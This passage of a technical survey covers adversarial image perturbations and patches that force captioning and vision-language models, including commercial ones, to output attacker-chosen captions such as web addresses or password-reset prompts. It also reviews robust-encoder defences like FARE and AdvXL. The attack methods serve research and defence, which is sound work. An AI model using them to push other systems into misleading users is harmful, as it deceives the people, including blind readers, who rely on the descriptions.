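The 94% rate represents 47 successes in 50 test images, so the true rate for that word could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. This uncertainty matters less than the narrow set of targets and the white-box access to BLIP's weights, gradients and attention. Parekh tested only BLIP, though other researchers have tried universal perturbations on commercial models.

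On a web page about the work, *One Patch to Rule Them All*, Parekh writes that the altered images look identical to humans. The paper doesn't support this for the seven-square attack, which concentrates the change in a few noisy squares, with no stated numerical limit on its strength. Parekh says a variant that scatters the change over the image looks more natural, but it needs far more pixels. It forced "cake" in 82% of images by changing 20% of the pixels, and in 98% by changing about a third.

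The fixed positions also make CaptionFool a digital attack. Someone with access to an image file can place the pattern exactly, but a sticker in front of a camera would rarely line up with BLIP's grid. Parekh didn't print the patterns or train them to withstand movement.

### Patches for newer models without their gradients

*Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Hu, 2026) reports an attack using printed patches against LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2. The attack needs only the models' replies. It queries a model with many slightly different patches and uses the replies to adjust the patch so that the output moves closer to the target text. On 100 photographed images, 70% to 76% of replies exactly matched the target, which was either "I don't know" or "I want to destroy the whole world together".

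These rates are averages over classification, captioning and question answering, so the rate for captioning alone could be much lower. An average of 75% could mean 100% on the other two tasks and only 25% on captioning. This is plausible because in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, an attack with a nearly identical target succeeded far less often on OpenFlamingo under captioning prompts than under questions. Liu and colleagues do show one forced reply to a request for a "concise overview" of an image.

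The published method also makes the high rates hard to explain. It starts from a natural picture, such as a dog, and changes it by at most 16/255, a small change for a camera to pick up. It scores each trial patch only by whether the reply's similarity to the target exceeds 0.55. At the start, all replies are likely to fall below that threshold, so the scores would not indicate which changes help.

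Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, use a more informative score, which rewards any change that brings the reply closer to the target. They divide an image into 49 blocks, blank out each in turn to see how much the reply changes, and then alter up to four of the most sensitive blocks. For captions, similarity to the target "Unknown" rose from 0.43–0.51 to 0.80–0.87. The attack stops once similarity passes 0.8, so the final scores largely reflect the stopping rule and don't show how often captions matched the target exactly. Using one pattern for all images worked less well because the sensitive blocks differ between images.

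Ai and colleagues report 100 to 300 queries per image, but their settings use 200 queries in every optimisation step. If those settings are right, a real attack would need far more queries than reported, and a commercial service could notice them or charge for them. They tested only digital images.

### Outside the laboratory

None of these experiments made a captioning system in everyday use produce the attacker's chosen caption. CAPatch came closest. It worked in hallways and in one outdoor scene, but the tests used recorded video, a model known to the attacker, and a cooperative wearer standing a few metres from the camera.

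Other physical attacks on newer models make captions wrong without targeting specific wording. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, shone a coloured triangle onto objects using a flashlight, a plastic sheet and a paper cut-out. One model then described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink". They give only selected examples of captions for real scenes, with no success rate. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests a patch for infrared cameras and measures how far captions depart from the scene.

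Work on object detectors gives reasons to expect lower success in the field. In 2024, Wei, Wang and colleagues found that physical attacks on person detectors often ignore how cameras process a scene, which makes the results unstable and hard to reproduce. CAPatch still worked on two surveillance cameras and a phone, with whole-caption success rates of 94.5% to 98.9%. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches were "entirely ineffective" in a harder trial, which filmed them from above in a desert.

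## Forcing captions on models seen only from outside, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models secret, so an attacker can't compute gradients through these models or even their image encoders. A black-box attacker has to either query the model many times or transfer a perturbation from open surrogate models. Researchers have mostly used transfer against commercial models.

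### Searching with captions as the only feedback

*Ask, Attend, Attack*, by Zeng and colleagues, targeted ViT-GPT2 and a version of Show, Attend and Tell. Both models are open, but the attack used only their captions. Captions provide poor feedback because each image had 196,608 colour values, and many changes to them leave the caption unchanged.

The attack uses differential evolution to search without gradients. It keeps a population of 40 altered copies of the image, mixes them to make new candidates, and keeps the candidates whose captions are better. The attack has three stages.

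In the Ask stage, the attacker names a subject, such as "animal" or "photograph", instead of a sentence. The attacker then searches for altered copies of the picture whose captions relate to that subject, and collects the nouns, adjectives and verbs from those captions. The attacker writes the target caption using these words, which the model has already produced for altered copies of the picture.

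The Attend stage determines where to put the noise. It finds the ImageNet category whose name is closest in meaning to the target caption, then uses a surrogate classifier, ResNet-50, to map the areas of the picture that count most towards that category. The noise is strongest in those areas.

The Attack stage searches for the target caption itself. For each copy xⱼ, it computes

vⱼ = xⱼ + 0.7 × (xₐ − x_b) + 0.7 × (x_best − xⱼ)

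where xₐ and x_b are two randomly chosen copies and x_best is the copy whose caption is currently closest to the target. If a colour value is 100 in xⱼ, 110 in xₐ, 105 in x_b and 120 in x_best, the new value is 117.5. A candidate takes each value from vⱼ with probability 0.7 and otherwise keeps the old one. It replaces xⱼ if its caption is at least as close to the target, as measured by CLIP's text encoder.

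On ViT-GPT2, this last stage took an average of 46.5 rounds. At 40 captions per round, that is about 1,860 queries per image, and the Ask stage needs more. The table shows how similar the resulting captions are to the target captions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | ViT-GPT2, BLEU-4 | ViT-GPT2, METEOR | Show, Attend and Tell, BLEU-4 | Show, Attend and Tell, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 0.240 | 0.201 | 0.229 | 0.210 |
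| Feature matching on the model's own encoder | 0.396 | 0.414 | 0.348 | 0.382 |
| Feature matching on CLIP instead | 0.246 | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.211 |
| Ask, Attend, Attack | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.799 | 0.855 |
| The same without Ask | 0.384 | 0.398 | 0.322 | 0.364 |

When the attacker chose the target from the list of words, the full attack came much closer to it than feature matching did. With other words, it did slightly worse than feature matching. The target "a bird is flying through air" produced "a bird is flying through the air", while "the helicopter is hovering in the sky" produced "a man is holding a knife in his hand". So the method is good at forcing captions that the picture is already close to, but is of little use to someone who needs a particular warning or web address.

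The changes in these tests were also large. They could average as much as 25 per colour value, apparently on the 0–255 scale, whereas a budget of 16/255 lets no single value change by more than 16.

Zeng and colleagues didn't test commercial models, and they acknowledge that a provider could stop the attack by limiting queries. Chat models also tend to word their replies differently each time, which would make it harder to tell whether a candidate had really improved.

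### Transfer from a single encoder

Attacks can fail to transfer at all. In the table's CLIP row, the attacker matched features on CLIP instead of the attacked model's own encoder, and the captions were no closer to the target than those of clean images.

Transfer attacks on vision-language models started with AttackVLM, which Zhao, Pang and colleagues introduced in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). Yuan, Mao and colleagues, in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), credit it with first showing that feature matching on encoders such as CLIP carries over to complete models such as LLaVA. One version of AttackVLM moves the image's CLIP vector towards the vector of the target caption. The other generates an image from the target caption with a text-to-image model, then matches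 the attacked image's features to those of the generated image.

In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared the text and drawing versions of AttackVLM on six open models with a budget of 8/255. The drawing version worked better on all six. On LLaVA, for example, it succeeded for 61.0% of images, compared with 27.6% for the text version. These rates probably depended on the surrogate being very similar or identical to the victim's encoder. Zeng and colleagues class AttackVLM as an attack with partial access for this reason. On GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude-3.5, the drawing version never succeeded in 100 attempts per model, even at 16/255.

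Generating an image from the target caption can also change which caption the attack produces. Zeng and colleagues had a text-to-image model draw "a man is watching tv". The image was accurate, but the captioning model described it as "a man sitting on a chair next to a fire hydrant". An attack that matched this image's features perfectly would still have produced the wrong caption.

### What cropping and several surrogates add

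Li and colleagues made transfer to commercial models work much better in 2025 with M-Attack, the attack whose GPT-4o results appeared earlier as an example of how success measures disagree. It seeks a perturbation that makes this sum large:

Σₘ cos(Eₘ(crop(x + δ)), Eₘ(crop′(t)))

Here t is the target picture, the sum runs over the surrogate encoders Eₘ, and cos is cosine similarity. At each step, the attack takes separate random crops of the altered image and the target picture, resizes them, and adjusts the altered image's pixels to increase the crops' similarity across all the encoders.

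Taking a new crop at every step forces the perturbation to work at many positions and sizes, so recognisable features of the target probably end up spread over the image. Without cropping, the perturbation has to work only for the whole image in one fixed position, and it can rely on patterns that exploit peculiarities of the surrogate and don't affect other models. Cropping also helps because the attacker doesn't know how a closed model resizes or divides its input.

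Using several surrogates helps for a similar reason. Each encoder has its own peculiarities, and a change that makes all of them encode the image as a dog is more likely to do the same to an encoder the attacker has never seen.

*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas on commercial models in May 2026, using 100 images and a budget of 16/255. As in Li and colleagues' own tests, a language model compared the victim's captions of the attacked image and the target picture, and a similarity score above 0.3 counted as success. B/16 and L/14 are two versions of CLIP.

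| Attack and surrogates | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, both | 2% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| M-Attack, B/16 | 43% | 50% | 26% | 25% | 21% |
| M-Attack, L/14 | 65% | 66% | 34% | 53% | 42% |
| M-Attack, both | 86% | 89% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

AttackVLM and M-Attack used the same two surrogate encoders here, so the choice of surrogates can't explain the gap between the first and last rows. Most of that gap probably comes from cropping, the most important difference between the attacks. Adding the second surrogate raised M-Attack's success rate by 21 to 29 percentage points over L/14 alone.

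Using several surrogates seems to help even more on newer models. Yuan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the similarity exceeded 0.5. By that measure, M-Attack with three CLIP encoders succeeded for 23.4% of images on GPT-5.4, 49.2% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 26.8% on Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 2%, 1% and 2% using B/16 alone.

### Commercial models in 2026

Later attacks kept the crops and surrogates and refined what they match.

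SGHA-Attack generates many images of a target caption with a text-to-image model and keeps the five that CLIP scores as closest to the text. Using several images makes the attack depend less on the details of any one. The attack also matches features from the middle layers of the encoder.

FRA-Attack, from Yuan and colleagues, filters the gradient at each step to weaken its finer patterns, which tend to be specific to the surrogate. It multiplies each component by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the broadest patterns to 1 for the finest. A component with d = 0.5 keeps about 35% of its strength.

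The strongest results come from IAU-FOA, which Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, published in October. M-Attack compares one summary vector per crop, while IAU-FOA also compares local details. It groups the patches of each image into ten clusters with similar features, then pairs the clusters of the altered image with those of the target picture so that

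Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ × (1 − sᵢⱼ)

is small, where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of clusters i and j, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight given to that pair. In the standard version of this method, every cluster has to be fully paired. A patch of sky would then have to match part of a dog if the target picture had no sky. IAU-FOA relaxes this rule for clusters without a good counterpart. It also varies the brightness and colour balance of the image during optimisation, and it uses five surrogates, including two that are not CLIP models.

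The table gives success rates at 16/255.

| Attack | Pairs per model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGHA-Attack | 100 | GPT-4o: 79% | Claude-3.5: 26% | Gemini-2.0: 67% |
| FRA-Attack | 1,000 | GPT-5.4: 44.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 50.8% |
| IAU-FOA | 1,000 | GPT-5.5: 69.6% | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% |
| IAU-FOA, August 2026 | 1,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

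For SGHA-Attack, GPT-4 judged whether the reply matched the target caption. For the other two, GPT-4o compared the victim model's captions of the attacked image and the target picture, and a score of about 0.5 or more counted as a success. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, had rates of 55.7% and 59.6%.

The improvement since M-Attack is only partly due to better surrogates. When Jia and colleagues gave M-Attack and IAU-FOA the same five surrogates, M-Attack succeeded for 28.5% of images on GPT-5.5 and IAU-FOA for 69.6%.

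Claude was at first the hardest of the three model families to attack, but later became one of the easiest. In tests by Wang and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded for 47% of images on GPT-4o and 7% on Claude-3.5. In later tests by Yuan and colleagues, it succeeded for 23.4% on GPT-5.4 and 49.2% on Claude Opus 4.6. The companies don't disclose their image encoders, so outsiders can only guess why. Anthropic may have switched to an encoder more like the public ones.

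Success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 8/255 and with 100 steps instead of 300, SGHA-Attack succeeded for only 20% of images on GPT-4o, 8% on Gemini-2.0 and 3% on Claude-3.5. Schlarmann and Hein needed at most 4/255 to force exact sentences on OpenFlamingo, but they had full access to the model.

Results from only 100 pairs can be quite inaccurate. When Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on six commercial models, it averaged 85.5% on 100 pairs but 75.0% on 1,000. Two rival attacks also scored about ten points higher on the 100 pairs, so those pairs were evidently easier. The rates for *DarkLLM* and SGHA-Attack could be too high or too low by a similar amount.

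Switching on reasoning barely changed FRA-Attack's success rate, which was then 46.1% on GPT-5.4, 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the model's processing of the image before reasoning begins.

JPEG compression at quality 75 didn't help much either, lowering IAU-FOA's average from 85.5% to 80.3% on the 100 pairs. The most effective of six defences, a neural network designed to remove adversarial noise, lowered it to 58.7%.

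These attacks can also work in the browser interfaces that ordinary users see. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describing an altered image of a panda as a dog and an altered image of a pizza as elephants. When the source image was a waterbird and the target was a pair of scissors, the replies only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works in a browser.

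### One perturbation for any image

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for every image. CaptionFool needed only one pattern per target caption, but it had full access to BLIP. A universal perturbation for a closed model has to work on both new images and an unknown model.

A perturbation made for one image rarely works on another. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 91.2% of the images its perturbations were optimised for, but on only 3.4% of other images given the same perturbations.

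TarVRoM-Attack optimises one perturbation per target picture on 20 different images. Random crops make the gradient noisy, and changing the source image at each step makes it noisier. The attack reduces this noise by using four views of the target picture, one of them centred on the area that the surrogate attends to most. Averaging over m independent crops divides the variance of the gradient by m. The attack also gives more weight to the parts of the source image that already resemble something in the target. It starts from a perturbation trained on many other targets instead of from zero, which raised success on GPT-4o from 52.0% to 61.7%.

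Lu and colleagues used 100 target pictures and tested each perturbation on 30 new images. They had also labelled every target with three keywords.

| Result on new images | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |
| At least one keyword | 52.0% | 52.6% | 14.5% |
| At least two keywords | 34.5% | 34.8% | 8.7% |
| All three keywords | 9.9% | 9.9% | 2.2% |

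Optimising the perturbation on more images made it work much better on new ones. With two images, it worked on 95% of those images but only 9% of new ones on GPT-4o. With 20, it worked on 85.5% of those images and 61.7% of new ones. A pattern that has to work on many images can't depend on a shadow or outline that happens to be in one of them.

*DarkLLM* removes the optimisation for each target as well. The attacker types an instruction to make a model identify an image as a given caption. A small language model converts the instruction into a vector, and a generator turns that vector into a perturbation without using the image it will alter. On the five commercial models in the earlier table, the better version of DarkLLM succeeded for 58.6% to 67.7% of images. This was worse than M-Attack with both surrogates, but M-Attack runs a new optimisation for every image.

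### From exact words to a judge's score

Chen and colleagues could require an exact match in 2017 because their target was a sentence and Show and Tell wrote short captions in a uniform style. In a transfer attack, the target is usually a picture, so there is no sentence to match. Commercial models also write longer and more varied descriptions, which would almost never match a target word for word. Researchers therefore began to measure similarity in meaning. AttackVLM compared the output with the target caption using CLIP's text encoder, and since M-Attack, researchers have usually had a language model judge the similarity.

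In one success that Wang and colleagues show, the picture was of a monkey and the target was "a baseball player gets ready to throw a pitch". GPT-4o's reply began, "The image appears to depict a baseball player in the act of pitching." A reader who relied on that description would be completely misled about the picture. But the reply doesn't match the target exactly, or even share a sequence of four words with it, so Chen and colleagues would have counted it as a failure.

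A 60% success rate on a commercial model therefore can't be compared directly with Show-and-Fool's 95.8%. Show-and-Fool would probably have scored close to 100% if a language model had judged its captions, because most of its 42 failures were near misses. With an exact match required, the attacks on commercial models would probably have scored close to zero. The transfer attackers also had a harder task because they didn't know the model's weights.

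Even success rates scored by a judge are comparable only if they use the same threshold. Sun and colleagues instructed their judge to score two captions from 0.3 to 0.5 when they have the "same general theme but different descriptions". Many successes seem to fall in this range. The universal attack by Lu and colleagues succeeded for 61.7% of images on GPT-4o, but the average similarity over all images was only 0.27. Even if every failure had scored zero, the successes would have averaged only about 0.44.

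The 0.3 threshold is lenient, but it still filters out unrelated captions. AttackVLM, which barely transfers, passed it for only 2% or 3% of images on commercial models, so few of the successes are likely to be chance matches.

Success rates also depend on the choice of targets and judge. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 95% of images in the original tests. Sun and colleagues, who used fewer surrogates, measured 86%. Wang and colleagues, who started from target captions and compared the replies with them, measured 47%.

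### Exact strings on closed models

None of the studies of commercial models discussed here reports that a transfer attack made a closed model write a chosen sentence word for word, but that was not the goal. Their attacks match the features of pictures, and their judges do not score the exact wording.

Making an unseen model output a specific web address would probably be difficult. Attacks transfer between models because different encoders represent a dog in similar ways, so a pattern that several encoders represent as a dog will probably be represented that way by another. This similarity doesn't help with a web address, because the output depends on how the unknown decoder responds to the features. Even on open models, Liu and Lao's attacks through CLIP features almost never produced the chosen phrases exactly.

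Querying avoids this limitation because the search compares the model's actual words with the target. In one test on a small open captioner, Zeng and colleagues found that the output matched the target caption completely when the population was large enough. However, that target used words from the Ask stage, and the search depended on being able to send the model as many images as needed.

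## Image encoders trained to resist forced captions, 2024 to 2026

If an attack barely changes the image encoder's features, the decoder will usually produce much the same caption, however much the attacker knows about the model. Most defences for vision-language models therefore retrain the encoder.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the attack looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the training loss the most. The training step then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on those perturbed images. The aim is to

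minimise over θ the average of max loss(θ, x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in magnitude

where y is the right answer for image x. The attack has to run again for every batch, because old perturbations lose their effect as the weights change. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual, so it is much cheaper to fine-tune an existing encoder briefly than to train a new one.

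TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP with class labels. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its feature vector with the vectors of phrases such as "A photo of a cat". Write φ(x) for the image's vector, ψ(tₖ) for the vector of the phrase for class k, and sₖ(x) for the cosine similarity of the two. For an image of class y, the loss is

TeCoA loss = max over z of −log [exp(s_y(z)) / Σₖ exp(sₖ(z))]

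where z can be any version of x within the perturbation budget. Lowering this loss makes a perturbed photograph of a cat still match the cat phrase better than the phrases for the other ImageNet classes.

Schlarmann and colleagues introduced FARE, which uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder, φ₀, and compares features directly:

FARE loss = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

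During training, the attack pushes the perturbed image's features as far as it can from the clean image's original features, and the weight update pulls them back. An encoder-only attacker tries to change the pixels until the image's features match those of another picture.

### Why FARE works in LLaVA without retraining

LLaVA's language model was trained on the features of the original CLIP. FARE's maximum is taken over images z that include the clean image x, so the squared distance between the new and old features of x cannot exceed the loss. If training makes the loss small, clean images keep almost the same features as before, and no perturbation within the budget can move them far. A user can then replace the encoder without changing the rest of LLaVA.

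TeCoA's loss depends only on how pictures compare with the ImageNet phrases, so features that matter for other subjects can drift. The loss also doesn't depend on the feature vector's length. If fine-tuning changed the vector (3, 4) to (6, 8), its cosine similarity with every phrase would stay the same, and so would the TeCoA loss. But the language model would receive a vector twice as long as the original. FARE's loss would penalize this change because the squared distance between the two vectors is 25.

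Schlarmann and colleagues measured both kinds of drift on 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean squared distance from the original CLIP model's features for the clean image, with attacks at 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
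| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's features are far from the original encoder's even on clean images, and an attack adds little to that distance. FARE's features stay close to the original encoder's on both clean and attacked images.

FARE's loss covers only the vector that summarises the whole image. LLaVA uses the vectors of individual patches from the second-last layer, which the loss does not constrain, so the argument for FARE does not fully apply to LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues saw no improvement when they included all the vectors in the loss, so the protection seems to carry over to the patches in practice.

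Training took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into the original CLIP.

### Six target captions on LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues then tried to make LLaVA-1.5 output six target captions, using 25 images for each. The targets included an insult, a command to send an email, advice to sell stocks and an instruction to visit a web address. The attacker had white-box access to the whole model, including the robust encoder, and ran APGD for 10,000 iterations. An attack succeeded if the output contained the target. The last column gives the CIDEr score with each encoder on clean COCO images, which shows any loss in caption quality.

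| Encoder in LLaVA | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 | Clean COCO CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 100% | 115.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 0% | 3.3% | 98.4 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 0% | 2.0% | 109.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 88.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 102.4 |

Each percentage comes from 150 attacks. The 3.3% and 2.0% rates represent five and three successes, which are too close to rank the two methods. Five of those eight successes were for the advice to sell stocks. Where the result is 0%, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The difference from the original CLIP is nevertheless nearly as large as possible.

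As on OpenFlamingo, success depended on long runs. With only 500 iterations at 2/255, the attack forced 59.3% of the targets on the original CLIP. In these short runs, the insult "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore" worked on all 25 images, while the sentence about side effects after vaccination, which is one word shorter, worked on 13. The images also differed, but length evidently isn't the only thing that makes a caption harder to force.

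### False captions from failed attacks

Schlarmann and colleagues call the encoders trained at 4/255 "completely robust" against these attacks. None of the attacks produced its target string, but a failed attack can still make the caption false. In one example, LLaVA with FARE described a clean photograph as "A person wearing a red jacket is skiing down a snowy hill." After the attack with the stock-market target, it wrote "A man is standing in front of a computer screen." The attack counts as a failure because the output doesn't advise selling stocks, but the caption would completely mislead a blind reader. The TeCoA encoder gave nearly the same false caption. Some of the target's meaning may have got through, since a computer screen is a plausible setting for stock trading.

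Untargeted attacks at 4/255 still cut the COCO score of LLaVA with FARE from 102.4 to 40.9. That is far better than the 3.1 LLaVA scored under attack with the original CLIP, but many of the captions must have been poor.

The robust encoders gave much better protection against attackers who didn't know about them. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images to ruin OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave the same images to LLaVA. LLaVA scored 25.5 with the original CLIP and 108.8 with FARE trained at 4/255, so the perturbations did little or no damage when LLaVA used FARE.

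In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial images transferred much better from FARE to ordinary CLIP than the reverse. Images perturbed against FARE at 8/255 lowered the COCO score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP from 126.5 to 44.9. Images perturbed against ordinary CLIP left LLaVA with FARE at 114.1, close to its clean score of 117.3. Attackers could therefore use a public robust encoder as a surrogate for models that still use ordinary CLIP.

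### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

Replacing CLIP with FARE trained at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's clean COCO score by 11%, while TeCoA trained at 4/255 lowered it by 24%. FARE trained at 2/255 lowered the score by only 5%, but a few targeted attacks at 4/255 still succeeded.

The loss was larger for fine detail. On TextVQA's questions about writing in pictures, accuracy fell from 37.1% with the original CLIP to 27.6% with FARE. Some captions also became vaguer or wrong. LLaVA with the original CLIP described a gloved person holding a vial of liquid, but with FARE it described a box instead of a vial. With either robust encoder, it described two horses in the snow as one horse.

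Another drawback of these encoders appears in bad weather and poor lighting. In the 2025 study, Malik and colleagues added natural-looking corruptions to COCO images at five levels of severity and measured how much of its caption score each encoder lost between the mildest level and the strongest. The last column shows AdvXL-G, an encoder discussed below that had far more adversarial training.

| Corruption | Original CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-G |
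|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 57% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 25% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 2% |

The robust encoders did better with JPEG compression, which, like the attacks, makes small changes throughout the image. They did far worse in fog and at low contrast, possibly because adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore faint differences between pixels, and those differences are most of what remains of a scene in fog.

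These drawbacks affect every user, while the protection matters only for attacked images. In a service that describes photos to blind people, an encoder that makes more mistakes on ordinary images could easily do more harm than the rare attacks it prevents. The tradeoff is better for an assistant that can send emails or open web pages, where one forced string might cause serious damage.

### Twice the perturbation budget

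In 2025 and again in 2026, Malik and colleagues repeated the targeted test with a budget of up to 8/255, twice the largest used to train FARE. Both times they used 25 COCO images, 10,000 APGD iterations and three targets: a web address to visit, "Please Reset Your Password" and the insult. Each rate is therefore based on 75 attacks.

The table gives the 2025 results. All three robust encoders were trained at 4/255. Sim-CLIP, like FARE, is a fine-tuned version of CLIP that stays close to the original features.

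| Encoder in LLaVA | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Caption CIDEr during attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| FARE | 0% | 12% | 53.9 |
| Sim-CLIP | 0% | 2.7% | 71.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 0% | 0% | 109.6 |

In June 2026, however, Malik and colleagues described targeted attacks on FARE at 8/255 as "largely successful", which doesn't fit a rate of 12%. Chance can't explain the difference, since nine successes in 75 point to a true rate between about 6% and 21%. For the 2026 tests they retrained FARE on images 336 pixels square instead of 224, which gives an attacker more than twice as many colour values to change. This may be part of the reason, but neither paper explains it. FARE is clearly weaker against perturbations larger than those it was trained on, but how much weaker is unsettled.

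In both studies, the encoders with much more adversarial training resisted the targeted attacks even at 8/255, and LLaVA still described the real picture well. None of the 75 attacks on AdvXL-G succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

FARE's encoder has to stay close to the original CLIP so that LLaVA can use its features. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits the encoder's robustness. They dropped the requirement and used public AdvXL encoders, which were adversarially trained on a huge collection of images and captions from the web. As in TeCoA, the training matched perturbed images with text vectors from a frozen CLIP text encoder. But web captions cover far more subjects than the ImageNet class names TeCoA used, which avoids one of TeCoA's main weaknesses.

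These encoders' features don't match CLIP's, so a user can't simply put one into an existing LLaVA. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's connecting layers on the new features, then tuned both those layers and the language model on instructions.

Before this expensive step, they used a cheap test to predict which encoders would suit a language model. They trained a single linear map W to turn each robust encoder's features φᵣ(x) into CLIP's features by minimising

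1 − cos(φ₀(x), W φᵣ(x))

and then checked how well the mapped features matched text while under attack. The large encoders trained on web data did well. Those trained only on ImageNet did much worse, and the full experiments bore this out. The table gives average CIDEr scores on COCO and Flickr30k. The attacks were untargeted and used the thorough APGD-Ensemble method at 8/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Adversarial training data | Clean | Attacked |
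|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| FARE | ImageNet, fine-tuning only | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, from scratch | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL-G | Web pictures and text, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web pictures and text | 96.1 | 41.6 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder it replaces, so the comparison is fair. It kept 96% of CLIP's clean score and scored more than three times as high as FARE under attack. Much of FARE's loss in clean score therefore seems to come from its short fine-tuning and small dataset rather than from robustness itself, though avoiding that loss means paying for the pretraining.

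Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images together with text is the critical factor, and that scale alone isn't enough. The ViT-B/16 result is weak evidence for this, because that encoder is smaller and saw far less data. The comparison between the two AdvXL encoders is stronger evidence. The larger one, AdvXL-G, did worse after extra training on ImageNet classes, both on clean images and under attack.

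A robust encoder doesn't protect a model that also uses a weak one. Some models use two encoders, so in 2025 Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with both AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP. Under a lighter attack at 4/255, its COCO score fell to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for AdvXL-G alone. The attacker needs to corrupt only the CLIP features, and the language model can't distinguish them from the reliable ones.

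### Why adversarial training failed on ordinary CLIP

During instruction tuning, Malik and colleagues kept LLaVA's original CLIP encoder frozen and tried to teach the rest of the model to cope with attacked images. For each training image, they ran three PGD steps through the whole model to search for a perturbation of at most 4/255 that made the correct answer less likely. They then trained the connecting layers and the language model to give the correct answer despite the perturbation.

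The average clean CIDEr score fell from 100.3 to 54.8. The score under a single APGD run at 4/255 also fell, from 9.6 to 3.3, and the stronger ensemble attack still brought the score to about zero.

Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to CLIP's fragile features. Because the encoder was frozen, an attack could move the features as far as before, so the language model often had to describe a picture from features that no longer represented it. Adjusting the language model cannot restore information the encoder has lost. The model could lower its training loss only by relying less on the image and more on the text and common answers, which would also explain why it got worse at describing clean pictures.

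The experiment shows that the defence has to start with the encoder's weights. TeCoA and FARE make CLIP robust by changing those weights through adversarial training. When Malik and colleagues applied the same procedure to LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L, the score under the ensemble attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5, but the clean score fell from 96.1 to 92.1. For captioning alone, this loss outweighs the gain. Updating the encoder as well during this stage lowered the attacked score to 35.1, probably because the short training damaged features that the long pretraining had made robust.

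### Adding random noise to the image

Adding random noise to each image before encoding it can also help protect a captioner that uses ordinary CLIP. This needs no training, and Malik and colleagues found that it raised caption scores under attack from near zero to roughly the level of robust models, with little effect on clean images.

Random noise weakens an attack because an attacked image gets its unusual features from many small pixel changes that work together, and noise disrupts that arrangement. The real content of the image is less sensitive, so a dog still looks like a dog when each pixel changes slightly at random. Malik and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the features of attacked images and those of the clean originals. For ordinary CLIP, it rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added noise. For their robust model, it was already about 0.95 without noise and barely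 changed when they added it.

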